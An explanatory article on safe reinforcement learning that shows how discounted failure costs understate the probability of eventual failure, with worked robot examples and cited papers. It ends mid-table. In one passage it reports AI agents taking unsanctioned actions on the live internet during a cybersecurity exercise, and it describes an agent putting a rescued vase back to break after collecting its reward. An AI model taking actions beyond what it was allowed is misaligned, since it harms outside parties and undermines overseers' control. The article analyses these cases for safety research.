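# Discounted and undiscounted cost as estimates of the probability that a learned policy ever enters an unsafe state

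## The probability of ever failing and the costs used to measure it

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Engineers apply it to walking robots, self-driving cars, chemical plants and the fine-tuning of language models. In many of these settings, some events are bad enough that the program should avoid them altogether, such as a robot falling over, a car hitting a pedestrian or a tank overflowing. The most direct measure of this danger is the probability that such an event ever happens. Many methods instead compute an expected sum of costs in which later costs count for less. When a failure costs 1 and can happen only once, this sum can be much smaller than the probability of failure, even though it looks like a probability because it lies between 0 and 1.

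### The model and a running example

Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each time step, the system is in a *state*, a description of everything that affects what happens next (for a car, its position and speed and those of whatever is nearby), and the learner takes an *action*. For each state and action, a *transition probability* gives the chance of each possible next state, regardless of how the system reached its current state. A *policy* is a rule that either picks one action in each state or gives each action a probability. An *unsafe state* is one the system must never enter. One run of the system is an *episode*. Unless stated otherwise, once the system enters an unsafe state, the episode counts as failed from then on.

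Suppose a robot starts on one spot and follows a fixed policy. At each step there, it enters an unsafe state with probability 0.001, reaches a permanently safe home with probability 0.001, and stays where it is with probability 0.998. The robot eventually leaves the spot with probability 1, and it is equally likely to fail or get home, so its probability of ever failing is 0.5. On average, it takes 500 steps to either fail or get home.

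### Four measures of failure

The *first-entry time*, τ, is the step at which the policy first enters an unsafe state, or infinity if it never does. For the robot, τ is infinite in half of all episodes. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) call this quantity the "first-violation time" and are mainly interested in the probability that it is infinite, meaning the system stays safe forever.

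The *eventual failure probability*, p, is the probability that the system ever fails, meaning that τ is finite. The *finite-horizon failure probability* is the probability that τ is at most a stated number of steps T. A *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a cost once for every step of delay, so a failure at step τ has a cost of γ^τ instead of 1. The *discounted failure value*, v, is the expected value of γ^τ, counted as zero for episodes that never fail. The *expected visit count* is the average number of steps that the system spends in unsafe states.

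| Measure | Definition | Value for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual failure probability, p | P(τ < ∞) | 0.5 |
| Finite-horizon failure probability | P(τ ≤ T) | 0.09 for T = 100; 0.43 for T = 1,000 |
| Discounted failure value, v | E[γ^τ], with γ^τ = 0 if τ is infinite | 0.083 for γ = 0.99 |
| Expected visit count | E[number of steps in unsafe states] | 0.5 if the episode ends at the first entry; more if the robot can enter again |

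The finite-horizon probability rises towards p as T grows, at a speed that depends on the system. For the robot, fewer than a fifth of the eventual failures happen in the first 100 steps. The discounted value includes every failure, however late, but gives late ones little weight. For a policy that can fail after the start, it equals p only when γ is 1. The same form also applies to good events. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy receives a reward equal to the discount factor raised to the power of the step at which it first arrives safely at its base.

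The expected visit count can exceed the probability of ever failing. Suppose that a technician returns the robot to its old spot after one step in the unsafe state. The chance of at least one failure is still 0.5, but the robot has an even chance of failing again after each return, so the expected number of unsafe steps N satisfies N = 0.5 × (1 + N), which gives N = 1. If each failure lasts ten steps before the technician arrives, the expected count is 10.

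*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares two safety constraints that correspond to these measures. One limits the probability that any state in an episode of fixed length is unsafe, which control theorists call a joint chance constraint. The other limits the expected discounted number of unsafe states. Problems with the chance constraint are hard to solve directly, so some researchers have replaced it with a limit on the undiscounted count. This substitute is conservative because the probability of at least one unsafe visit never exceeds the expected number of visits. An episode with three visits adds three to the count but only one to the number of failed episodes. A discounted count, however, can be lower than the probability of failure. With γ = 0.99 and episodes that end at the first entry, the robot's discounted count is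 0.083, the same as its discounted failure value, while its true probability of failure is 0.5.

### Value functions and the Bellman equation

A *value function* gives the expected sum of future rewards or costs from each state under a given policy, usually with a discount. Both p and v are value functions if the first entry into an unsafe state has a cost of 1. They must account for future states because failure can be unavoidable from a state that is not itself unsafe. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. They call such a state irrecoverable, and its probability of eventual failure is already 1.

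The probability of failure can also be defined for a state and an action together, as the probability that the system ever fails if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. A learned function that estimates this probability is called a *safety critic*. The probability depends on the policy's later choices as well as the current action. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) illustrates this with a small example. An agent starts between a failure state on its left and a second position on its right, with a goal beyond the second position. At the start, it can choose left or right, and it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.3. At the second position it has no choice, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or returns to the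 start with probability 0.7. Choosing left first leads to failure with probability 0.89 if the policy chooses left again on every return to the start, but with probability 0.82 if it chooses right on every return.

Lee and colleagues set the limit at 0.85, between the two figures, and gave the agent a reason to prefer left, the quicker way to end the episode. A simple learner then keeps switching between left and right. While its policy is to go right, a single move left appears to meet the limit, so it switches to left. Once its policy is to go left, the failure probability exceeds the limit, so it switches back. Failure probability is therefore a property of a whole policy, and a value for one action means little unless the policy followed afterwards is known.

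A *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a state through the values of its possible successors. For the robot's eventual failure probability it reads

p = 0.001 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 + 0.998 × p

where 1 is the value of the unsafe state, 0 is the value of home, and the last term covers the case in which the robot stays put. Subtracting 0.998 × p from both sides leaves 0.002 × p = 0.001, so p = 0.5, as symmetry already told us. For the discounted failure value, the whole right-hand side takes a factor γ:

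v = γ × (0.001 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 + 0.998 × v)

With γ = 0.99 this gives the 0.083 in the table.

### Why reinforcement learning discounts

The textbook reason for discounting is that the total reward in an episode that never ends can otherwise be infinite. If no single reward exceeds M, the discounted total is at most M/(1 − γ), according to course slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI). With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times M. This reason does not apply to a failure that has a cost of 1 and can happen only once, since the total is at most 1 even without a discount. It matters when penalties continue after the failure, as in the work of Thomas and colleagues. They treat an unsafe state as one that the system never leaves and deduct a penalty C at every step spent there, which adds up to C/(1 − γ) with a discount and to infinity without one.

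A better reason to discount is that it ensures convergence when programs solve Bellman equations by iteration. Programs usually use this method rather than algebra, starting from a guess for every state and repeatedly replacing each guess with the right-hand side of the equation. A discount makes this update a *contraction*, meaning that each update shrinks the distance between any two sets of guesses to at most γ times its previous value. Repeating the update therefore leads to the same answer from any starting guesses.

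Without the discount, the estimate can be wrong even for the robot. Home leads only to home, so the undiscounted update for home replaces its value with itself. If the program starts with a guess of 0.3 for home, that value never changes, and the estimate of the robot's failure probability settles at 0.65 instead of 0.5. With γ = 0.99, repeated updates shrink the value of home to zero. The undiscounted update also finds the right answer if the value of home is set to zero by hand, but that requires a list of the permanently safe states, which nobody has for a large problem.

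Li and colleagues say they add a discount to their safety equations because the equations lack a contraction without one. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, makes the same argument about an equation for the *safety margin value*, which is the worst value that a signed safety signal will take at any future time. Without a discount, that equation is also unsuitable for producing learning targets directly. The argument is weaker when the horizon is finite. The method in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backwards through a limited number of steps and needs no discount to converge. The paper still keeps a discount as an option, saying it can provide "a denser signal" in tasks where a system must reach a goal and avoid danger on the way.

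People also discount to make learning less noisy. For the robot, if a learner records 1 for a failed episode and 0 for a safe one, the standard deviation is 0.5. If it records γ^τ for a failure instead, with γ = 0.99, the standard deviation drops to about 0.19. The learner can also stop observing each episode early, since a failure after step 500 has a weight of less than 0.007. But much of the apparent gain in precision comes from estimating a smaller number. Relative to the mean, the noise increases. The standard deviation equals the mean without discounting and is more than twice the mean with it, so the discounted value is harder to estimate to within, say, 10% of itself.

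### Risk as the probability of entering an error state

The use of p as a measure of risk in reinforcement learning goes back to *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) and a longer treatment, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005). Until then, "risk" in the field had mostly meant the variance of the return or its worst outcomes. Geibel and Wysotzki were concerned with failures such as a chemical plant exploding when the pressure passes a threshold. It seemed wrong to them to fold the cost of an explosion into the return, which represents the plant's yield, when lives are at stake. A large penalty would discourage explosions but leave their probability unknown. They therefore defined the risk of a policy, from a given starting state, as the probability that it ever enters an error state, and sought the policy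 with the best return among those whose risk stays below a threshold chosen by the user. To make this risk learnable, they assigned a cost of 1 exactly once, when the system passes from an error state into an extra end state. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost, with a discount factor of 1, equals the risk.

They also defined a discounted risk, identical to v. Their algorithm uses a weighted sum of return and risk, and it may oscillate between policies if the return is discounted and the risk is not. Giving both the same discount guarantees convergence for a fixed weight in a finite problem. The discounted risk is the failure probability of a different process, one that stops at every step with probability 1 − γ. Geibel and Wysotzki state that it never exceeds the true risk and that using it "leads to an underestimation of the actual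 risk". They therefore kept both estimates for every state, using the discounted one for learning and the undiscounted one to decide when the weight on the return had become too large.

They tested this on a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges, a 0.21 probability that a move went astray, a discount factor of 0.9 and a risk limit of 0.13. Learning with the discounted risk produced the same policy as learning with the true risk. This is mild reassurance at best, because failures on so small a grid come early and are discounted little, and because the undiscounted risk was still used to check whether a policy met the limit. In their main application, controlling a feed tank over 16 time steps, they used no discount, so the risk there is the probability of failing within those 16 steps.

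Later work with deep neural networks mostly kept the discounted estimate and dropped the undiscounted one. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes its safety critic as an estimate of the true probability of future failure, but trains it with a discounted Bellman equation. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) more carefully calls its estimate the "expected discounted probability of constraint violation", and notes that it becomes the actual probability of a future violation if the discount factor is 1 and episodes end on violation.

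## Why discounting understates the probability of eventual failure

With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot's discounted failure value is 0.083, about a sixth of its true failure probability of 0.5. The discounted value is the probability of failure multiplied by a factor that depends only on when the failures happen.

### The timing factor

A fraction p of the episodes fail, and the rest add nothing to the discounted failure value v, so

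v = p × E[γ^τ | τ < ∞] + (1 − p) × 0 = p × E[γ^τ | τ < ∞]

where the bar means "given that" the episode fails. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the same split in a proof about an agent's chance of reaching any given state. Nothing in it depends on whether the state is unsafe.

The second factor, the timing factor, is the average discount among failed episodes. It equals 1 if every failure happens at step 0 and is lower if some happen later. For the robot, the chance of leaving its spot at step k is 0.002 × 0.998^(k−1), whether it fails or gets home. Summing γ^k with these weights gives a timing factor of 0.002γ/(1 − 0.998γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 0.165, and half of that gives the 0.083.

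The timing factor can be far smaller when failures happen late. Suppose a different policy fails in 30% of episodes, always at step 500, perhaps because a motor overheats. With γ = 0.99, the timing factor is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, so the discounted cost v is about 0.002. An engineer who read v as a probability would expect one failure in 500 episodes, but the expected number is 150.

The robot's failures also come at step 500 on average, yet its timing factor is 25 times as large because its failures are spread out and the early ones are discounted much less. Failures in the first 100 steps make up 18% of all the robot's failures but 70% of its discounted value. In general, if failures come at step m on average, the timing factor is at least γ^m, and it equals γ^m only when they all come at step m. The average time to failure is therefore not enough to recover p from v.

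We also can't tell from v alone which of its two factors is small. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, point out that a smaller value can mean either a less likely violation or a more distant one. They subtract a multiple of the value from the reward, so that simulated robots steer away from danger before reaching it, and adjust the multiple using each episode's undiscounted total cost. Giving more weight to imminent danger is reasonable for that purpose, and they do not use the value as a safety guarantee.

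In an experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent undid its own rescue of a vase because a discounted measure treated a state that was slow to reach as partly unreachable. They rewarded the agent for taking the vase off a conveyor belt, where it would otherwise break at the end. They also penalised the agent if its actions made it harder to reach the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, taking the vase off the belt incurred a penalty, because putting it back takes time. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Without the discount, a penalty that counted only losses of reachability did not have this effect, since the agent could still put the vase back. The choice of comparison state also contributed to the problem, which went away when each state was compared with what would have happened if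 the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Understating the probability of failure makes a policy look safer than it is, whereas understating the probability of success is a cautious error. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks such as driving a warehouse vehicle to a loading dock without hitting anyone. Their discounted value is a lower bound on the probability of success, and they find that it is roughly that probability multiplied by a timing factor. If the discounted value meets the required probability of success, the true probability does too.

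Pan and colleagues estimate the timing factor from successful runs and divide the estimate by it. On FrozenLake, a small simulated task, this brought the estimate closer to the true probability, although the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. The same correction is less attractive for failures because it needs a good sample of failed episodes, which a fairly safe policy seldom produces. Anyone with enough complete episodes to collect that sample can estimate the probability directly by counting the failures.

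### Failure before a random stopping time

Geibel and Wysotzki's reading of v, as the failure probability of a process that stops at every step with probability 1 − γ, follows from a short calculation. Let L be the last step that such a process reaches. To reach step k, it must survive k chances of being stopped, so P(L ≥ k) = γ^k, whatever the system is doing. A failure that would have happened at step k now happens only if L is at least k. Adding up over all steps gives

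P(τ ≤ L) = Σ P(τ = k) × γ^k = v

Simsir and colleagues prove this for the first step at which a policy incurs a cost. Their version also covers episodes that end for ordinary reasons, such as completing the task, and counts them as zero if they end before the policy incurs a cost.

With γ = 0.99, the random stop comes after 99 steps on average. At each step the robot has a 1% chance of being stopped, but only about a 0.2% chance of leaving its spot. About 83% of episodes therefore end with the robot still on the spot, and the other 17% split evenly between failing and getting home. Most of the episodes that would eventually have failed are stopped before the robot leaves its spot, so the discounted cost doesn't count them as failures.

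Discounting would be the right calculation if the robot's owner switched it off at random, with a 1% chance at each step regardless of what it was doing. *λ-Reachability* also interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues, in its equation for the safety margin value. But people usually choose a discount factor to make learning stable, and there is no reason for it to match how long they will use the system.

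Li and colleagues prove a matching result for the chance of staying safe. Let g_t be 1 if the system is safe at step t and 0 if it is not. Their discounted safety value is

(1 − γ) × E[Σ γ^t × g_0 × g_1 × … × g_t]

where the sum runs over all steps t from 0 onwards. The product g_0 × … × g_t is 1 if the system has been safe at every step up to t, which is the same as τ > t, and is 0 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore P(τ > t). The weight (1 − γ)γ^t is the probability that the random stop comes at exactly t, so the safety value equals

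Σ P(L = t) × P(τ > t) = P(τ > L)

The last step works because the stopping time does not depend on what the system does.

The discounted safety value is thus the probability that the system is still safe when the episode stops. This includes episodes that would have failed later, so the value overstates the chance of staying safe forever by the probability of such episodes, P(L < τ < ∞). This equals p − v, the same amount by which v understates the chance of failing. For the robot with γ = 0.99, the safety value is 0.917, but the true chance of staying safe forever is 0.5. For the policy whose failures occur at step 500, the safety value is 0.998 and the true chance is 0.7.

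Li and colleagues train their policies to keep this value above 1 − δ, for some small δ. If δ were 0.1, the robot would pass. In their tests on a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the method kept violations near zero. Speeding is probably a favourable case, because the robot breaks the limit soon after the actions that cause it, so the discount removes little.

### Constant hazard

The gap is largest when a small risk continues indefinitely. The *hazard rate*, h, is the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. Suppose h is above zero and the same at every step, and the policy can never reach a state where it is permanently safe. The probability of surviving n steps is (1 − h)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the policy eventually fails with probability 1, however small h is.

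The Bellman equation for the discounted value is

v = γ × (h × 1 + (1 − h) × v)

Collecting the terms in v gives

v = hγ / (1 − γ(1 − h))

With a failure probability of h = 0.001 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted cost is 0.00099/0.01099, or about 0.09, even though the policy is certain to fail eventually.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by γ makes it easier to interpret:

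v = h / (h + (1 − γ)/γ)

The discounted value v is the probability that failure happens before the random stop. It reaches one half only when the hazard rate h is about as large as 1 − γ, which for γ = 0.99 means a failure roughly every hundred steps. At the same γ, v is close to 99h when h is much smaller than 1 − γ. For example, v is 0.0098 when h is 0.0001 and 0.00099 when h is 0.00001, although the probability of eventual failure is 1 in both cases.

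The discounted value is therefore a fair guide to the risk over the next hundred steps or so, but it contains very little information about how long the system will remain exposed to that risk. The original robot, for comparison, has the same chance of failing at each step, 0.001, but also an equal chance of getting home. Removing the home doubles the probability of eventual failure, from 0.5 to 1, but raises the discounted value only from 0.083 to 0.090.

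### Raising the discount factor towards 1

An obvious remedy is to choose a discount factor closer to 1. The table shows the effect on the three examples.

| γ | v for the robot (p = 0.5) | v for failure at step 500 (p = 0.3) | v for constant hazard of 0.001 (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.333 | 0.182 | 0.500 |
| 0.9999 | 0.476 | 0.285 | 0.909 |

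In every column v rises towards p. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed policy. They split the expected value as above, into episodes that fail and episodes that never do. In an episode that fails at step τ, γ^τ approaches 1 as γ approaches 1, however large τ is. The timing factor is the average of γ^τ over failing episodes, so it also rises to 1. An episode that never fails contributes zero for every γ below 1, and therefore zero in the limit. So v tends to p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

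Li and colleagues derive the same limit for their safety value with a different argument, which shows how the speed of convergence depends on the policy. As t grows, P(τ > t) falls towards the probability of staying safe forever. For any small ε, there is a step N after which P(τ > t) stays within ε of that limit. The terms before N have a combined weight of at most N × (1 − γ) in the discounted sum, so their effect disappears as γ approaches 1, and the later terms differ from the limit by at most ε. But N depends on how late the policy can fail. If N is in the millions, γ must be within about a millionth of 1 before the early terms stop mattering.

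No single discount factor below 1 is close enough to 1 for every policy. Consider a policy that is certain to fail at step n and at no other time. Its discounted value is γ^n, which is about 0.00005 when γ = 0.9999 and n = 100,000. For any fixed γ below 1, a long enough delay brings the discounted value arbitrarily close to 0, while the probability of eventual failure remains 1. Pan and colleagues use a theorem with the same limitation. If a policy's true probability of success is above a threshold, the discounted value also reaches that threshold for some discount factor, but that factor depends on the policy and the starting state.

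The order in which γ and the policy are chosen matters even more when a program searches for the best policy. Krakovna and colleagues extend their limit to the policy that is best at reaching a target. They assume that the best discounted value has a limit as γ approaches 1, which it does, because every policy's discounted value rises with γ and none exceeds 1. Safety, however, requires the policy that is *least* likely to reach the target, and for that the extension can fail. Suppose that the available policies are the ones just described, one for each n. For any fixed γ, the search can find a discounted value arbitrarily close to zero by choosing a policy that fails later, although every policy is certain to fail. This cannot happen in a problem with finitely many states and actions, where comparing a finite number of policies is enough and a γ sufficiently close to 1 works for all of them.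 How close depends on the problem, and if γ is too low, a search can select the more dangerous of two policies.

If failures occur at step m on average, the timing factor is at least γ^m, which is at least 1 − m(1 − γ), so v falls short of p by at most a fraction m(1 − γ). This bound can be used to choose γ when m is known. For the robot, m is 500, so γ = 0.9999 keeps the shortfall within 500 × 0.0001, or 5%, and the actual shortfall is 4.8%. But m is unknown until the policy's failures have been measured, and it changes as the policy learns. If training mostly removes early failures, m goes up, and a discount factor that was adequate at the start may become too low.

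A higher γ also weakens the convergence guarantee that discounting provides. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds of Bellman updates guarantee a hundredfold reduction in the initial error, but the same guarantee takes about 46,000 rounds with γ = 0.9999.

### When the discounted value is zero

For any discount factor between 0 and 1, v is zero exactly when p is zero. If the policy never fails, every episode contributes zero to v. If it fails with positive probability, each failing episode contributes γ^τ, which is small for a late failure but always greater than zero, so v is positive. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* contains the corresponding result for arriving safely at a base. A policy has a positive discounted value in exactly those states from which it has some chance of arriving safely. The equivalence also means that the safety value of Li and colleagues is 1 exactly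 when the system stays safe forever with probability 1.

When failure is certain, p is 1, but v can be anything from just above 0 to 1, depending on when the failure comes, and it reaches 1 only if the system starts in an unsafe state.

The equivalence justifies using a discounted cost when the goal is to rule out failure completely. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected discounted cost to be zero wherever a policy can achieve that. This cost differs from v because it includes repeated visits and the severity of each violation. But because no cost is negative, the total is still zero exactly when the policy stays safe.

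The same method also uses a number strictly between 0 and 1, where the equivalence does not help. Ganai and colleagues define a function that gives the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint. They use it to decide how much to weight earning reward against reducing violations in each state. To make learning converge, they multiply the next state's value by a discount factor slightly below 1. The program therefore learns the discounted value for the safest policy. This value is still zero wherever the true probability is zero, but it is too low wherever a later failure is possible, which puts too much weight on reward.

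Even the zero case is harder to use when v is estimated from data, because a learned value is almost never exactly zero and a small v does not imply a small p. If every episode ends by step T, each failure contributes at least γ^T, so p is at most v/γ^T. This bound is weak for long episodes. In the tests by Simsir and colleagues, episodes last 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, a failure at the end of such an episode has a weight of about 0.00004. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% would therefore require v to be below 0.0000004, and no ordinary learned estimate is accurate enough to establish that.

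## Turning a probability limit into a cost limit or a penalty

Suppose a designer accepts a failure probability of at most 5%. Most training methods can't use that number directly, so the designer has to convert it into either a limit on the expected total cost or a penalty subtracted from the reward. The result can be too lenient if the cost is discounted, or too strict if the same failure is counted many times.

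### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process in which each step produces a cost as well as a reward. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most the *cost limit*. A simple safety cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 for every other step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form of this problem for an episode with steps 0 to T. Both totals include a discount factor, which may be 1.

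One common way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into an adjustable price. The program multiplies the cost by a weight λ, subtracts it from the reward and trains a policy on the result with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It then compares the policy's expected cost with the limit d and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (expected cost − d))

where η is a small step size. The weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Researchers call λ a Lagrange multiplier and the procedure a primal-dual method. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, use it to find policies that stay in a safe set with a required probability.

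A limit on expected cost is not itself a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that such a limit can allow a violation in every episode if the total cost is low enough. For example, if the limit is an average of one unsafe step per episode, a policy that takes exactly one unsafe step in every episode meets it, although its failure probability is 1.

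### Repeated visits and first entries

When a discounted count of unsafe steps is used to estimate the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, discounting lowers the estimate and repeated visits raise it. The table shows the combined effect at γ = 0.99 for the robot that a technician returns to its old spot after each failure.

| Unsafe steps per failure | Probability of at least one failure | Expected visit count | Discounted visit count |
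|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.85 |

When each failure lasts six steps, the two errors happen to nearly cancel. A slower technician would change the discounted count without changing the chance that the robot ever fails.

The difference between counting events and counting failed episodes also appears in tests of AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of the runs, in July 2026, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. That is an average of 0.16 actions per run, but only 8% of runs contained any. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. It averaged 0.40 actions per run, and 21% of its runs contained at least one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

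The average is higher than the share of affected runs because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. These results would exceed a limit of 0.1 on the average number of actions per run, but not the same limit on the share of runs with at least one action. The share of runs is the relevant figure if a single action is unacceptable. The average is more useful if each further action does further harm.

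### When a visit limit guarantees a probability limit

Without a discount, the visit count errs only on the side of caution. Let N be the number of steps that an episode spends in unsafe states. Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, says that a quantity that is never negative reaches a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. For a = 1 this gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

The visit count N is at least 1 in every failed episode and 0 in every other, so its expected value is at least the probability that an episode fails. If the expected value is at most δ, so is the probability of failure.

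Paternain and colleagues prove this for episodes of fixed length. If the expected fraction of safe steps is at least 1 − δ/(T + 1), the policy stays safe throughout the episode with probability at least 1 − δ. An episode has T + 1 steps, so this condition is equivalent to limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ.

A policy that meets the probability limit can still exceed the visit limit. If its failure probability is δ, its expected visit count can be as high as δ(T + 1), which happens when failed episodes are unsafe from beginning to end. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a policy with a 5% failure probability can average anywhere from 0.05 to 50 unsafe steps per episode, and only a policy at the bottom of that range meets a visit limit of 0.05. To guarantee that some policy meets the visit limit, Paternain and colleagues assume that at least one policy has a failure probability of at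 most δ/(T + 1), or 0.00005 here.

The stricter limit can reduce the reward that a policy is able to earn. Chen and colleagues prove that the best return under the probability limit is at least the best return under the visit limit. It exceeds it by at most

λ* × δT/(T + 1)

where λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the visit limit. This multiplier measures how much return the policy would gain per unit if the designer lowered the required fraction of safe steps. The potential loss is therefore small where safety is easy to achieve and large where it conflicts with the task. The result assumes that the learner can represent every possible policy, although a rich enough neural network adds only a small error.

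If the episode ends at the first entry into an unsafe state, the expected visit count equals the failure probability, so limiting the count instead of the probability loses no reward. Ending the episode makes more sense for a crash than for speeding, because a speeding vehicle can slow down and still finish its task.

### How much a discount weakens the guarantee

With a discount, the argument from Markov's inequality no longer works directly. Mestres and colleagues calculate how much of the guarantee remains. They charge 1 − δ/(T + 1) for each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) for each safe one, and they require the expected discounted total to be at most zero. Let U_t be 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Their requirement is then

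E[Σ γ^t U_t] ≤ δ/(T + 1) × Σ γ^t

with both sums running from step 0 to step T. The right-hand side is δ multiplied by the average discount weight in the episode.

No step in the episode has a weight below γ^T. Dividing the discounted count by γ^T therefore gives at least the undiscounted count, which is at least the failure probability:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[Σ U_t] ≤ E[Σ γ^t U_t] / γ^T ≤ κ × δ

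where

κ = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γ^T)

The designer asked for a failure probability of at most δ, but the cost limit guarantees only that it is at most κδ. Without a discount, κ is 1. The table gives its value for other cases.

| Steps in the episode | κ for γ = 0.99 | κ for γ = 0.999 | κ for γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.71 | 1.05 | 1.005 |
| 500 | 30 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 2,293 | 1.72 | 1.05 |

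An episode of 1,000 steps is realistic. In the drone tests by Mestres and colleagues, the policy makes 100 decisions a second for ten seconds. At that length, with γ = 0.99, the guarantee is uninformative unless δ is below about 0.0004, because otherwise its bound on the probability is 1 or more.

A better proof could not improve this bound. Consider a policy that is safe until the last step and then fails with probability q. Its discounted cost is qγ^T, which meets the requirement whenever q is at most κδ. If the designer sets δ to 0.001, a policy that is certain to fail at step 999 meets the requirement. Policies in practice can be far from this worst case, and Mestres and colleagues found that theirs were safer than guaranteed. They kept a discount because, together with a smoothed version of the cost, it worked better in their experiments.

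Their exact repair is to replace the constant δ/(T + 1) in the cost with

δγ^T(1 − γ) / (1 − γ^(T+1))

This change makes the requirement E[Σ γ^t U_t] ≤ δγ^T. The new limit treats every unsafe step as though it had the weight of the last one, so the failure probability is again at most δ. However, the limit is extremely strict for early failures. With δ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the discounted count must stay below about 0.0000044. A policy that fails only at step 10 may do so in at most about one episode in 200,000, although the designer was willing to accept one in ten.

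For tasks with no fixed end, even this repair guarantees safety only for a limited period. Paternain and colleagues show that if the discounted count over an unlimited future is at most δγ^K, the policy stays safe up to step K with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, K = 500 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.00033. A policy that is certain to fail at step 800 has a discounted count of 0.00032, so it meets the limit.

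### Assuming that costs are evenly spread

The first requirement of Mestres and colleagues, before the repair, amounts to a simple way of converting an undiscounted episode limit into a discounted one. If d is the limit on the undiscounted cost, the discounted limit is

d × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ))

For 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, this divides the limit by ten. The conversion is exact if the expected cost is the same at every step, because discounting then reduces the total cost and the limit by the same factor. The converted limit is too loose when most of the cost comes late and too tight when most of it comes early.

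Both errors appear in the earlier examples. The policy with the overheating motor fails in 30% of episodes, always at step 500. It violates an undiscounted limit of 0.1, but its discounted cost of 0.002 is below the converted limit of 0.01. The original robot, without the technician, fails within 1,000 steps with probability 0.43. It satisfies an undiscounted limit of 0.5, but its discounted cost of 0.083 exceeds the converted limit of 0.05 because a constant hazard makes early first entries more common than late ones.

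The primal-dual method does not require this conversion. The program can train its policy on discounted costs and still compare undiscounted episode totals with the original limit when it updates λ, as Simsir and colleagues do. The comparison then has the right units, although the discounted training signal may still penalize late failures only slightly.

To evaluate a finished policy, Mestres and colleagues report the fraction of episodes with at least one violation, and Chen and colleagues report the fraction with none. Both fractions count each episode once, without discounting, so researchers can use either to detect a poor conversion from the probability limit to a cost limit or penalty.

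### Limiting the probability directly

Chen and colleagues attribute the popularity of cost limits to a technical obstacle. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction that most increases an expected total, and for a long time no comparable formula was available for the probability that a whole episode stays safe. They use one from their own earlier work. Let G be 1 if every step of the episode is safe and 0 otherwise. For a policy π with adjustable parameters, the gradient of the probability of safety is

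E[G × Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)]

where the sum runs over the actions in the episode and ∇ log π points in the direction that makes an action more likely. After a safe episode, the program makes all the actions in it slightly more likely. After a failed episode, it changes nothing. The formula needs no discount because G refers to the whole episode.

But it is noisy, because an action gets the same credit whether or not it affected safety. Chen and colleagues reduce the noise by replacing the outcome of the remaining steps with an estimate of the probability that they will be safe. They compared both versions with an ordinary cost limit. The tasks were a simulated lunar landing with a speed limit and two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated safety problems. The table shows the percentage of test episodes that were safe throughout. For the landing, it lists the noisier version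 first.

| Task | No safety constraint | Cost limit | Probability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar landing | 84.3 | 89.0 | 93.3 and 95.3 |
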